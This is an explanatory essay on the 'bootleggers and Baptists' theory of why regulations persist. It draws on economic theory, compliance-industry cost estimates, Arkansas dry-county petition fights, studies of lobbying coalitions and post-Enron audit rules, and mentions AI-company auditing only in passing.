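# Compliance industries and bootleggers-and-Baptists coalitions behind lasting regulation

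## Why private interests and moral advocates may keep a rule alive

According to the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of why some regulations last, a rule is hardest to remove when it has support from both people who believe in its purpose and people who make money from it. The name comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported those laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also had reason to like them because they had no legal competition on Sundays. Economists now use "bootlegger" as a technical term, without accusation, for anyone who supports a rule and gains money from it, whether or not the rule achieves its aim. A "Baptist", or advocate, is anyone who supports the rule on moral or public-interest grounds.

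The theory matters most for rules that stay in force after the danger behind them has shrunk, or after experts have come to think it smaller than they feared. By then auditors, consultants, trainers and safety officers may earn a living from the rule, and established companies may have adapted to it. The rule may last because these groups profit from it. Another explanation deserves equal weight: the rule works, and its supporters stay for that reason. Which explanation is right matters for some old regulations and some very new ones, such as those for screening orders of synthetic DNA and for auditing the safety of AI companies.

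### The companies that feared deregulation

The economist Bruce Yandle came to the idea while reviewing other agencies' proposed regulations at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body he joined in 1976. At first, he was convinced that regulators wasted money because they knew too little economics. Petrochemical plants, for instance, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when one target for the whole plant would have achieved the same result for much less money.

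In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle recalled that many of the regulators turned out to know quite a bit of economics. The industries that bore the cost of regulation did not always want relief from the rules, and their representatives were occasionally "even fearful that we would succeed in getting rid of some of them". He went back to his university unable to explain this.

Bruce Yandle had first assumed that regulators were trying to minimize society's costs and failing. He then assumed instead that they minimize their own costs, which include those of making mistakes, enforcing rules and annoying legislators. On that assumption, a crude uniform rule makes sense because it leaves few decisions to get wrong and is easy to check. Companies and unions want protection from competitors, new technology and losses, and a carefully drafted rule can provide it while the public sees only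 the rule's stated purpose.

Susan Dudley, an economist with long experience of regulation inside government, concluded in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that companies favour less regulation in general, yet coalitions form to resist particular acts of deregulation.

### What each partner supplies

Advocates publicly give politicians a reason for the rule that voters already respect. Bootleggers stay in the background and supply money and other political help from the profits they expect. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), insisted that neither contribution is enough alone: "It takes both." Together they let a politician endorse a popular value and collect support from the people who profit. Advocates also watch for violations, which matters more once the law is in force. In doing so, they police, free of charge, a restriction that bootleggers profit from.

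Yandle does not say so explicitly, but his argument implies that the pairing of private interests and moral advocates should help a rule most when public attention fades. People who earn a regular income from the rule still have a reason to defend it when the advocates' energy drops.

Bootleggers care about a rule's exact wording, which advocates often do not. A ban on Sunday alcohol sales suited both bootleggers and Baptists, whereas a ban on Sunday drinking would have suited the Baptists but ruined the bootleggers. Yandle's favourite modern case is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even those burning low-sulphur coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States celebrated, as did most environmental groups. Miners of low-sulphur western coal lost an advantage, and electricity customers paid for the scrubbers.

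A rule can benefit producers simply by limiting output. In the early 1990s, court decisions and federal rules to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal timberland to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own. Lumber prices soared, and the company's first-quarter earnings rose 81%, to $86.6 million. Those earnings help explain why Weyerhaeuser could accept the restrictions, without implying that it invented the threat to the owl.

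The partners do not have to know each other. The John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the growth of social regulation* (2015) summarises four kinds of pairing that Yandle and his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, describe in their 2014 book on the theory. A company may use the advocates' language without involving them. The two groups may pursue the same goal separately. Companies may openly support advocacy groups. Or a government may organise the coalition itself. Sloboda (2017), reviewing *Bootleggers and Baptists*, cites the book's example of President Clinton, who brought the housing industry and campaigners for home ownership together to loosen lending standards.

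The partners in such a coalition need never meet. Simmons, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and political entrepreneurs*, thinks it unlikely that the preacher and the moonshiner meet to discuss Sunday sales; more probably each talks to the same go-between, a politician or lobbyist who sees an opening. Both may also be sincere. Art Carden, who reviewed the 2014 book for the Independent Institute, writes that when a study argued that occupational licences in Alabama raise the incomes of those who hold them, professional associations replied that licensing was about safety. Carden answers that the licences restrict competition even if the associations are sincere. If motives do not determine a rule's effects, then the fact that someone profits from a rule is not evidence that it is useless.

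Such coalitions can also lose. Carden retells a case from late nineteenth-century London, where pub owners and Methodists both wanted to stop the Salvation Army because it was drawing away the pubs' customers and the chapels' members. They failed, partly because the *Times* defended the Army's right to speak.

### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

Yandle was adding to an argument that the Chicago economist George Stigler had made twelve years earlier in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. On this view, an industry most wants the state to give it control over the entry of new rivals. Cash is less attractive because it draws newcomers who take a share. Stigler's example was the US quota on oil imports, which he thought cost the country at least $5 billion a year. Refiners could keep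 the quota to themselves, whereas they would have had to split a subsidy with every new refinery.

Everyone else put up with it because $5 billion, spread over about 200 million people, came to about $25 each, too little for anyone to study the matter, let alone fight over it. The refiners stood to gain enough to justify a great deal of effort. Mancur Olson had already explained the difficulty of organising in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone in a group benefits from a favourable law whether or not they helped to pay for the campaign, so each member is tempted to leave the work to the others, especially in a large group. Stigler's lesson from Olson was that the compact group of producers will organise better than the mass of consumers, according to ProMarket (2021), an online magazine on business and politics.

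Stigler's evidence is more mixed than his famous sentence suggests. His best case is truck weight limits. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farms owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (trucks could not yet take that business) and where roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. But road quality is a public concern, since heavy trucks wreck bad roads, so his results reflect both public and private interests. His figures on when states began to license barbers, lawyers and other occupations fitted his theory less well, as he admitted.

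Later writers have mostly accepted Stigler's insight but made more modest claims for it. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague, argued that no single group gets everything it wants, because regulators have to balance competing demands. He also points out, as the blog Conversable Economist reports in *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that rules with real health or safety benefits can still favour big established firms. For example, proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective costs a large company proportionally less than a small one. Yandle described his own theory, that an industry usually needs someone respectable to argue for the regulation it wants, as a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman.

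### What breaks the arrangement

Yandle expected full-scale deregulation to be rare, but in 1983 he could point to recent examples. He listed technology first among the things that can break up a coalition. Microwave links, computers and satellites overtook the telephone wires on which AT&T had its monopoly. The rules that protected the monopoly also kept AT&T out of newer lines of business, which had come to offer more growth than the monopoly did.

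The costs of a rule can also change. Regulation forced truckers to take roundabout routes and drive home empty, which became expensive enough to create demand for reform when fuel prices jumped. Population shifts had a similar effect because the old routes no longer matched where people lived. Consumers or taxpayers can turn against a rule once they learn that it costs them more than it gives them. Institutions also change for separate reasons, such as when a commission shrinks, control of a congressional committee changes, or a president appoints someone like Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the airline regulator.

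The list has no separate entry for the danger going away. A lower threat assessment could help end a rule only as new information that persuades advocates or the public that the rule is no longer worth the burden it imposes. It would not directly affect the income of people who earn money from the rule. If the theory is right, news that the danger has fallen should often fail to end a rule, and a change in someone's costs should succeed more often.

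### Incumbents who gain when rivals pay more

People can make money from a rule in two ways. Nearly all of Yandle's bootleggers are incumbents, firms already established in a market, and they gain because the rule burdens their competitors more than them. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

If a rule costs every firm $2 million a year, whatever its size, a firm that sells a million units pays $2 a unit, while one that sells 20,000 pays $100 a unit and may well close or never open. Salop and Scheffman (1983) noted in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the leading firm almost nothing. They also saw that this is better for the firm than a price war because it does not have to lose money first.

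The large firm still pays its $2, so whether it gains depends on the price. Its profit is (p − c) × q, where p is the price, c its average cost and q the number of units it sells. If q doesn't change, the rule is profitable when p rises by more than c. If the small firms leave and the price rises by $5, the large firm gains $3 million a year. If the price rises by only $1, because customers can buy other things instead, it loses $1 million a year and has reason to lobby for repeal. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, derived this condition and described an unusual case in which every firm gains. If the rule raises the cost of the last and most expensive units the industry makes, the price can rise by more than any firm's average cost does. The rule then has the same effect as a price-fixing agreement that the firms could not have made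 themselves. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, showed that in a wide range of models a firm can profit even when its own fixed costs rise as much as its rivals' or more.

Incumbents' profit does not explain a rule that could not plausibly have raised rivals' costs. If the rule could have raised them, that possibility proves little, because, as Salop and colleagues stressed, the same rule may benefit both consumers and a group of producers. In 1984, they found little decisive evidence either way.

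### Compliance industries that live on the work

The other way to earn money from a rule is to do the work it creates. Auditors, certifiers, consultants, trainers, screening companies and in-house compliance officers may together be called a compliance industry. Its revenue is a cost to whoever has to comply.

Yandle's 1983 essay largely overlooks people paid to do compliance work. He suggested that a reformer should start by cutting regulatory paperwork, which would leave regulators and companies better off and nobody worse off, and he expected this to save 300 million hours between 1981 and 1983. But people were earning wages for many of those hours. Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied how groups seek favours from government, came closer to recognising this in *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (1986). He observed that the officials who administer government programmes, and advise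 politicians on reforming them, draw salaries that depend on large and complex structures, so they are unlikely to recommend something simple.

An incumbent and an auditor can both defend a rule but want different things from it. The incumbent wants compliance to be cheap for itself and expensive for other firms. It would welcome an exemption for firms already in the market, but the auditor would then lose most of its clients. The auditor wants the rule to cover every firm and require recurring work. In-house compliance officers may work for a company that is lobbying to abolish the rule that created their jobs. By Olson's logic, a compliance industry with a few big firms or a strong professional association should also defend a rule more effectively than thousands of scattered consultants.

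### The transitional gains trap

Tullock explained why people may resist the repeal of a rule even when they earn no unusual profit from it. Suppose a city issues a fixed number of taxi licences, an example from the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*. Each licence lets its holder earn $10,000 a year more than they could without it. If money earns 5% elsewhere, a buyer will pay up to $200,000 for the licence, because 5% of $200,000 is $10,000. The people who held licences when they became scarce keep the gain when they sell, while the latest buyer earns only an ordinary return on $200,000. If the city then lets anyone drive a taxi, that buyer loses the full $200,000.

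Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, sought to explain why so many programmes seem to do nothing for the industries they are meant to help, yet are so hard to stop. The first generation received the gain. The present holders earn only normal returns and would lose heavily if the scheme ended. They have also done nothing wrong, so repeal looks unfair as well as painful. Carden and Moore (2025), in *The transitional gains trap*, likewise use the idea to explain why beneficiaries fight for privileges that yield only the ordinary competitive return.

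The price of a licence also reflects how likely buyers think repeal is. If there is a one-in-twenty chance each year that the city will scrap the licences, the same $10,000 a year is worth only about $100,000, so the lower price has already compensated the buyer for part of the loss from repeal.

Compliance work seldom comes with a licence that its holder can sell, but people still invest money and years in training for it. Tullock's example of the first American state university is a close parallel. Its early graduates gained because degrees were scarce, but more students came until a degree paid no better than going straight to work. A specialist in a particular regulation may likewise earn ordinary pay and have training that would be worth little if the regulation ended.

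### How a rule creates its own supporters

A compliance industry can hardly have lobbied for the rule that created it. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a policy changes the politics that follow it. Pierson (1993) reviewed the research in *When Effect Becomes Cause* and observed that interest groups often seem to follow a policy instead of preceding it. Policies create "spoils", and the people who receive them organise to keep them and to ask for more. American Civil War veterans, for example, organised to demand better pensions after the first improvements. Policies can also build up a group's resources, as when Sweden gave trade unions authority over unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join. Feedback can also work against a policy. The broad US regulations of the early 1970s affected so many industries at once that they helped unite scattered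 businesses in opposition. Pierson cautioned that these examples were only illustrations, and that nobody knew how common such effects were or when to expect them.

The amount of compliance work gives a rough idea of how large this constituency may be. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates that work across the whole US economy. It scores 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combines the scores with official data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on such tasks, depending on how strictly one defines them. The total reached $239 billion in 2014, or $289 billion with equipment. On the strict definition, the share of wages grew slowly, from about 1.48% in 2002 to 1.58% in 2014, according to *Tracking the Cost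 of Complying with Government Regulation*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

The $239 billion estimate does not measure the size of a lobby. About a third of all occupations, including nurse practitioners and insurance clerks, involve some regulatory tasks, and a nurse who fills in forms for an hour a day might be glad to stop. The estimate also leaves out the outside accountants, lawyers and consultants who have the clearest stake in particular rules. In industry surveys that Trebbi and colleagues cite, outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. If that is right, most compliance workers are employed by the firms that bear these costs, which makes the workers hard to organise.

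Their results also complicate the story about incumbents. Firms with around 500 employees spend the largest share of wages on compliance, about 47% more than the smallest firms and 18% more than the largest. Fixed costs alone would burden the smallest firms most, but exemptions protect them, and the largest firms spread the cost over more staff. On average, then, compliance costs give an incumbent more of an advantage over a mid-sized company that is catching up than over a start-up.

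### Five questions for every case

Yandle wrote in 1999 that once he had explained the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seemed to be everywhere. That should worry anyone who wants to use the theory, because almost every rule makes money for somebody and has a supporter with a good cause, so finding both does little to explain why the rule survived. Such coalitions do exist, and *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* documents some in Arkansas from disclosure reports, but it is harder to show that a coalition kept a rule alive. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, make a similar complaint about research on regulatory capture, the steering of a rule or regulator towards the interests of those it regulates or pays. Generations of researchers have found correlations between what agencies decide and what industries want, but have had great difficulty demonstrating capture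 itself. Five questions help to separate the claim that a coalition existed from the claim that it made the rule last.

1. Who depends on the rule for income? The answer should separate incumbents from the compliance industry, and people who would lose a livelihood from people who would lose an hour of forms.
2. Did they act to keep it? An interest that nobody defended with money, testimony, lawsuits or letters explains nothing.
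3. Did they side with advocates? If a paid interest defended the rule alone and won, that supports Stigler more than Yandle. The two groups need not have coordinated, but they should have pushed for the same thing at the same time.
4. Did the rule survive a serious attempt to remove it after the threat assessment or the estimated benefit fell? Many rules last because no one gets round to repealing them. A rule that has never faced a real attack has not shown that its supporters can protect it, and one that survived while the danger was still acute may simply have been needed.
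5. Would it have survived on its merits? This is the hardest to answer, since it asks about a world without the paid supporters. The best evidence would come from similar rules that had no such constituency, from independent estimates of the rule's costs and benefits, and from the conduct of people who had nothing to gain. If the payers themselves wanted to keep the rule, and had no rivals to burden with it, the likeliest reason is that it was doing them some good.

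## Testing the theory: dry counties in Arkansas and studies of lobbying coalitions

Most accounts of bootleggers and Baptists start with a rule that survived and work backwards to its supporters, which makes the theory very hard to refute. Suppose a hundred rules each have one supporter who profits from the rule and one who believes in it, and legislators repeal eighty of them anyway. Anyone who studies only the remaining twenty will find a coalition behind every one and miss that four out of five such coalitions lost. A fairer test needs cases where coalitions lost as well as cases where they won, and should preferably compare the same rule in many places, so that fewer other things differ.

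Each of the 75 counties in Arkansas can ban the sale of alcohol, which makes it "dry", and since the 1990s campaigners have repeatedly tried to turn dry counties "wet". State law requires the committees on both sides to disclose their donors. The economist Jeremy Horpedahl examined those disclosures for *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*. In *Not-So-Unlikely Coalitions*, a shorter account of the same research, Horpedahl (2021) calls the result an almost literal case of Yandle's metaphor. The Baptists are churches, many of them Baptist, and the bootleggers are legal liquor stores just over the border in wet counties, where people from dry counties buy alcohol.

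Those stores have a lot to lose. *A Spirited Revolution* (Harper, 2016), a law review article that argues for abolishing the system, mentions one store that got as much as 65% of its business from neighbouring dry counties. Restaurants in dry counties can serve alcohol if they register as private clubs, but they had to buy it from stores at retail prices because wholesalers could not deliver to them. One restaurateur spent $250,000 a year that way. The stores are incumbents that profit because the law bans their competitors. Nobody pays them to help with compliance, so the evidence from Arkansas can be used to test only the part of the theory that concerns incumbents.

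### The 38% rule

Campaigners need signatures from 38% of a county's registered voters to put legalisation on its ballot. Other local measures in Arkansas need signatures equal to 15% of the number of people who voted in the last general election. Saline County had 66,398 registered voters in 2012, of whom 39,178 voted. Harper calculates that an ordinary measure there would have needed 5,877 signatures, while an alcohol measure needed 25,231, nearly two-thirds of the number of people who voted.

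People disagree about why the threshold is so high. The legislature raised it to 30% in 1985 and to 38% in 1993. The sponsor of the 1993 increase said frequent alcohol votes were polarising communities. Harper traces that increase to a 1986 vote in which Conway County came within 33 votes of going dry, so legislators may have been thinking of wet counties at least as much as dry ones. A former head of the state's alcohol regulator believed the aim was to protect dry counties and the liquor stores on their borders.

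Whatever the intention, the rule moved the contest from the election to the petition. Horpedahl, in *Arkansas’ Alcohol Fight*, counted 21 attempts to legalise sales in a county from 1993 through the votes of 2020. Only ten got enough signatures, and all ten passed. This is roughly what one would expect, since in every election for which he had data, the signatures required equalled more than half the votes cast. Opponents who buy advertisements once the question is on the ballot are probably wasting their money.

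Opponents do better to keep the question off the ballot, and the cheapest way to do so is often to sue over the signatures. Arkansas has many petition rules, and its courts insist on strict compliance. In Independence County in 2016, the county clerk refused to count 424 otherwise valid signatures because each was on a petition part that someone from outside the county had also signed. The organisers challenged the law behind that decision in the Arkansas Supreme Court case *Keep Our Dollars in Independence County v. Mitchell* (2017), after the election. Lawsuits cost more than most churches can raise, so the liquor stores help pay for them.

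### Sharp County, with and without the liquor stores

Two committees opposed legalisation in Sharp County in 2008. One raised just over $18,000, nearly all of it from local churches. The other raised just over $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and from distributors across the state line in Missouri. In its registration papers, the second committee said its purpose was to "disqualify" the question from the ballot. Together, the committees spent 94.5% of their money on legal fees.

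The case shows what the money paid for. The petition needed 4,369 signatures. Its organisers handed in 5,017, and the county clerk accepted 4,620, 251 more than needed. Opponents then filed two suits, which the judge joined for trial. After hearing from a forensic document examiner, he struck out 461 signatures. He rejected 238 because they were on 23 pages where one person had apparently signed for several, and one because a husband had signed for his wife. He rejected the other 222 because a woman collecting signatures had signed most of her sworn statements before taking them to the notary, who was supposed to watch her sign. This left the petition 210 signatures short. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the decision in *Save Energy Reap Taxes v. Shaw* (2008), less than three weeks before the election, and the county did not vote on the question that year.

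The churches were unhappy to share a courtroom with the liquor trade. A member of their group told a newspaper that taking alcohol money had always been out of the question. Horpedahl sees no reason to doubt him, and the theory does not require the two sides to cooperate.

In 2012 campaigners tried again. The churches formed a committee and raised about $11,000, but no liquor-store committee appeared. The question reached the ballot and passed.

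Horpedahl takes the two elections as showing that churches win with the liquor stores but not alone. The elections were held in the same county under the same rule, only four years apart, but the absence of the stores was not the only difference. In 2012 the church committee spent over three-quarters of its money on advertising and nothing on lawyers. In 2008 the two committees together had only about $4,000 left after legal fees, so the churches must have paid lawyers around $14,000 or more out of their own $18,000. They could have afforded a smaller version of the same lawsuit in 2012, so they may have lacked advice as much as money. The organisers may also have learned from 2008 and collected a petition with fewer flaws, in which case a lawsuit might have failed whoever paid for it.

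### The other counties

Elsewhere the pattern is much the same. From Marion County's vote in 2006 to 2020, 11 counties legalised sales, and in ten of them liquor stores had formed no opposing committee or raised very little. Saline County was the exception. Petition drives failed in seven counties in 2014 and 2016, and twice in one of them, and almost all of these counties had an identifiable liquor-store group. These are the contests for which Horpedahl gives a figure or reports that liquor sellers stayed out:

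| County and year | Raised by liquor sellers to oppose legalisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marion, 2006 | nothing | legalised |
| Sharp, 2008 | about $56,000 | kept off the ballot |
| Sharp, 2012 | nothing | legalised |
| Craighead, 2014 | $119,900 | never reached the ballot |
| Faulkner, 2014 | $280,000 | never reached the ballot |
| Saline, 2014 | $157,500 | legalised |
| Johnson, 2016 | more than $300,000 | never reached the ballot |

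In Saline County, supporters of legalisation raised over $700,000, mostly from Walmart, which wanted to sell alcohol there. Opponents sued over the signatures, as usual, and won in the lower court. The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed that ruling four days before the election, in *Our Community, Our Dollars v. Bullock* (2014). So the only large liquor-store campaign that lost came close to winning, even though supporters of legalisation had more than four times as much money.

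Wealthy backers may explain some of the other victories too. Two grandsons of Walmart's founder paid for the first stage of the petition drive in Benton County, according to a news report on the website of Walton College, the University of Arkansas's business school. A professional company set out to collect about 40,000 signatures, and the county went wet in 2012. But corporate money was not always enough, and both drives in Independence County failed. Arkansas Business reported that Walmart gave $82,000 to a campaign there, which needed 8,000 signatures and was aiming for 12,000 to be safe.

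### What the churches added

Horpedahl found that churches helped in nearly every case, often without spending anything. In Craighead County, liquor stores in two neighbouring counties provided all the money for the registered opposition. The local television station did not mention these donations in its coverage, but it interviewed the head of a religious group, who called the people gathering signatures "a bunch of greedy carpet baggers". Yandle described this division of labour, in which one partner pays and the other speaks in public.

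It is harder to tell whether the liquor stores needed the churches. Churches are everywhere in Arkansas. Horpedahl found evidence of both partners in all but two of the counties where a drive failed, and even in those two, local media mentioned some religious opposition. Because the stores' money varied from county to county and the churches' disapproval hardly did, comparing counties can show the effect of removing the money but almost nothing about the effect of removing the moral opposition. The tactic that worked was a lawsuit about notaries and handwriting, and a judge would presumably have struck out the same signatures without any church opposition. As far as the disclosures go, the results fit Stigler's theory, in which an organised industry gets what it wants, about as well as they fit Yandle's.

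Newton County offers contrary evidence. Neither side registered a committee there in 2014. A pastor announced that his church would display the names of everyone who signed the petition, which he said would let people check for forgeries. Newspaper advertisements asked readers whether they wanted to bring "sorrow and misery to little children". The shopkeeper behind the petition needed 2,200 signatures and just missed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *A spirited fight breaks out over local alcohol bans in Arkansas*. Moral pressure seems to have been enough in this small rural county, where most people would know the names on the list. But the same pastor had also displayed signers' names in neighbouring Boone County in 2010, and the petition there succeeded.

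### Did the stores pick fights they could win?

The spending in these contests is public record, an advantage that most studies of such coalitions lack. Its effect is less certain because the stores chose where to spend. A store owner who hears that a petition has 250 names to spare and a careless canvasser has good reason to hire a lawyer, but little reason if the petition has thousands to spare. If all store owners reasoned this way, their spending would be correlated with failed petitions even if it had caused few of the failures.

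Horpedahl says he does not know why the stores stayed out of Sharp County in 2012. He concludes that they must no longer have thought the fight worthwhile, and leaves the reason to future research. His explanation for some other counties is simpler: they are surrounded by dry counties, so no liquor store is close enough to have a stake in the outcome. This suggests a better test than comparing spending, because a county's location is fixed. If petitions succeed more often in surrounded counties than in similar ones that border a wet county, it would be hard to attribute the difference to stores choosing fights they expected to win. The test would need enough counties of each kind, which Arkansas may not have.

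Dry laws may also last because people want them. In 2014 Arkansans voted against legalising alcohol sales across the whole state. Liquor stores openly joined preachers in the campaign against the measure and supplied much of its money, so the result is an imperfect measure of opinion, but many voters evidently thought that counties should decide for themselves. People also disagreed about whether dry laws do any good. One pastor expected new sales to bring more drunk driving. The mayor of Harrison, in Boone County, told the Los Angeles Times that drunk-driving arrests had fallen from 262 in the four years to 2011 to 155 since then. His figures are weak evidence either way, because the second period was shorter and the county voted to go wet in the middle of the first.

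The counties that did vote fit this explanation less well, because all of them chose to go wet. Sharp County did so four years after a court had stopped it from voting. Van Buren County went wet in 2020 with more than 63% of the vote, according to the television station THV11, after a lawsuit from opponents had failed. These counties are not typical, since petitioners in each had already collected signatures from 38% of voters. But in at least some places, the ban probably stayed in force after it had lost majority support.

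### Larger samples

Political scientists have used much larger collections of cases to study the more general question of whether coalitions of unlike groups succeed more often than coalitions of similar ones. Dodyk (2024) reviews the research in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* and notes that the first studies, from 2004 and 2006, found that groups that lobbied in coalitions did no better than others, or did worse. Later studies have found benefits, but only for certain coalitions or in certain conditions.

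Geoffrey Lorenz's dissertation, *Prioritized Interests* (2017), the basis for an article in the *Journal of Politics*, examines which bills the committees of the US Congress take up. It covers 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, using records from the non-profit MapLight of which groups publicly supported or opposed each one. Lorenz sorted the groups into 430 industries and causes and counted how many different ones stood on each side, so three drug companies count as one interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three. He then subtracted the opponents' count from the supporters' and looked at whether a committee held a session to amend the bill or sent it on to the full chamber.

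Bills with more diverse support were more likely to get that attention, and Lorenz considers the difference substantial. With other things equal, larger coalitions tended to do slightly worse, as he explained in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Campaign contributions from the interests on each side made no detectable difference. His explanation is that committees have little time, so their leaders prefer bills that look likely to pass, and diverse support is a sign of that. Diversity mattered more when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, which fits this explanation.

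This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the theory of bootleggers and Baptists. Lorenz counts groups that took the same side whether or not they worked together, which suits a theory about partners who may never meet. But his measure does not distinguish financial interests from moral ones. Five industries with no moral advocate among them score five, while one industry and one church score two. The finding on contributions also fits poorly with Yandle's account, in which the bootleggers' main contribution to the coalition is money. However, Lorenz measured donations to politicians, whereas the money in Arkansas paid for lawyers.

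Lorenz's sample overrepresents bills that advance, because MapLight follows bills that make the news or make progress. Committees had approved 21% of the bills in his sample, compared with 7% of all bills. He argues that this probably makes the effect of diversity look smaller than it is. But a bill with good prospects might also attract a wider range of supporters, which would make the effect look larger. Lorenz controlled for the number of groups involved and thought it unlikely that groups drawn to a promising bill would consistently be of new kinds and on the same side.

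Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 coalitions lobbying on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and measured how far each got the policy it wanted. More diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than coalitions of similar groups on issues where many groups were active, but less successful on issues that attracted few lobbyists. Junk argues that dissimilar groups find it hard to work together but try harder when competition is fierce, which is also when politicians worry most about making a decision that lacks broad support.

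This is a problem for one implication of Yandle's argument, that the pairing should help a rule most once public attention has faded. If Junk's result carries over, a rule that the public has forgotten would be safer with a narrow group of defenders. The result may not carry over completely, because a serious attempt at repeal would bring the lobbyists back and the issue would no longer be quiet. Also, a liquor store and a church that act separately avoid the difficulties of working together.

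Government agencies also seem to respond to diversity in coalitions. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments co-signed by several organisations on nearly 350 rules that US federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that contained different kinds of organisation. Business-dominated and bipartisan coalitions had no such advantage.

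### Does broad support mean a better rule?

These correlations may arise partly because good proposals attract diverse coalitions. If a business group and a charity that usually disagree both support a proposal, it may simply be a good one, and a politician who listens to them is using sensible evidence. Lorenz leans toward this explanation and suggests that the influence of interest groups may be more benign than people assume.

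Dodyk built a mathematical model in which the opposite can happen. Two groups want a policymaker to replace the status quo. Each can pay to study whether a proposal is good, then show the policymaker the result or withhold it. With the values Dodyk uses in his figures, a proposal starts with a 25% chance of being good, and one favourable study raises this to 60%. If the groups lobby separately for different proposals, each shows a favourable study if it has one, and the policymaker can put that proposal's chance of being good at 60%. If they form a coalition behind one proposal, they can study it twice and show only a favourable result. The policymaker cannot tell whether a second study was unfavourable or never took place. A proposal with at least one favourable result from two studies has about a 51% chance of being good, and one with mixed results has only a 33% chance. A policymaker who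 is lukewarm about the status quo will still accept the coalition's proposal, and will on average get a worse one than if the groups had competed.

When the policymaker needs a lot of convincing, Dodyk's two groups instead pool what they know and everyone gains, so the model does not show that coalitions commonly hide evidence. But it does mean that the success of broad coalitions is not enough to show which of the two explanations for a lasting rule is right. Researchers would have to check separately whether the rules those coalitions defend achieve their aims.

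### Blocking a change and outliving a danger

Nearly all of this evidence is about whether a coalition can pass or block a change. None of it tests whether supporters keep a rule in place after its original danger has shrunk. The Arkansas case involved no discovery that alcohol was safer than people had thought. Lorenz studied which bills advance in committee, not how long laws last, and Junk's coalitions were by definition already active.

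An existing rule starts with an advantage. If only 7% of bills in Congress get through committee, a bill to repeal a forgotten rule will most likely die there even if nobody defends the rule. Arkansas illustrates how much procedure alone can matter. From 1935, a county could vote on banning alcohol only if 35% of its voters signed a petition, and no county held a vote. In 1942, the state's voters lowered the requirement to 15%. Within two years, Horpedahl reports, 21 counties had voted and 18 had gone dry.

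## Audits of company accounts after Enron

The auditors of American public companies are a compliance industry, unlike the liquor stores in Arkansas, which were incumbents protecting a market. In 2002 a new law gave the auditors a large task that their clients have to pay for. Congress and regulators have been trying to narrow that task for most of the time since, which has left a long record of who defended it and how often they won.

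Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals brought down the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 404 deals with internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment may not also record it. Under section 404(a), managers must report every year on whether these controls work. Under section 404(b), the company's outside auditor must test the controls and give its own opinion, called an attestation. This adds work because auditors have to test controls that they would normally leave alone if they were checking only the accounts, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress.

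The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates the stock market. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work, writes the standards they must follow and punishes violations. Some proposals for overseeing AI developers would copy it.

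Companies pay their own auditors, and Congress was worried about this long-standing conflict of interest. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, which gave Andersen little reason to upset its client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left companies paying their auditors, but it barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the board instead of the managers.

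Auditors did not ask for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Their main professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), lobbied against the Senate bill that became the Act. If auditors later defended it, the law created their interest in doing so, as the idea of policy feedback would predict.

### What attestation costs

Attestation was expensive at first. GAO cites a study covering 2004 to 2007 in which audit fees rose by more than 50% in the year a company first had to comply, compared with about 8% at companies that were already complying. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its original standard with one that required fewer procedures, and the first-year increase is now smaller. Among 98 companies that lost an exemption between 2019 and 2023, GAO found a median increase in audit fees of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had often begun to rise the year before,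 because some companies pay their auditor for a practice run.

An older survey suggests that auditors' fees make up almost half of what companies subject to section 404(b) spend on complying with section 404 as a whole. The rest goes on staff, consultants and software.

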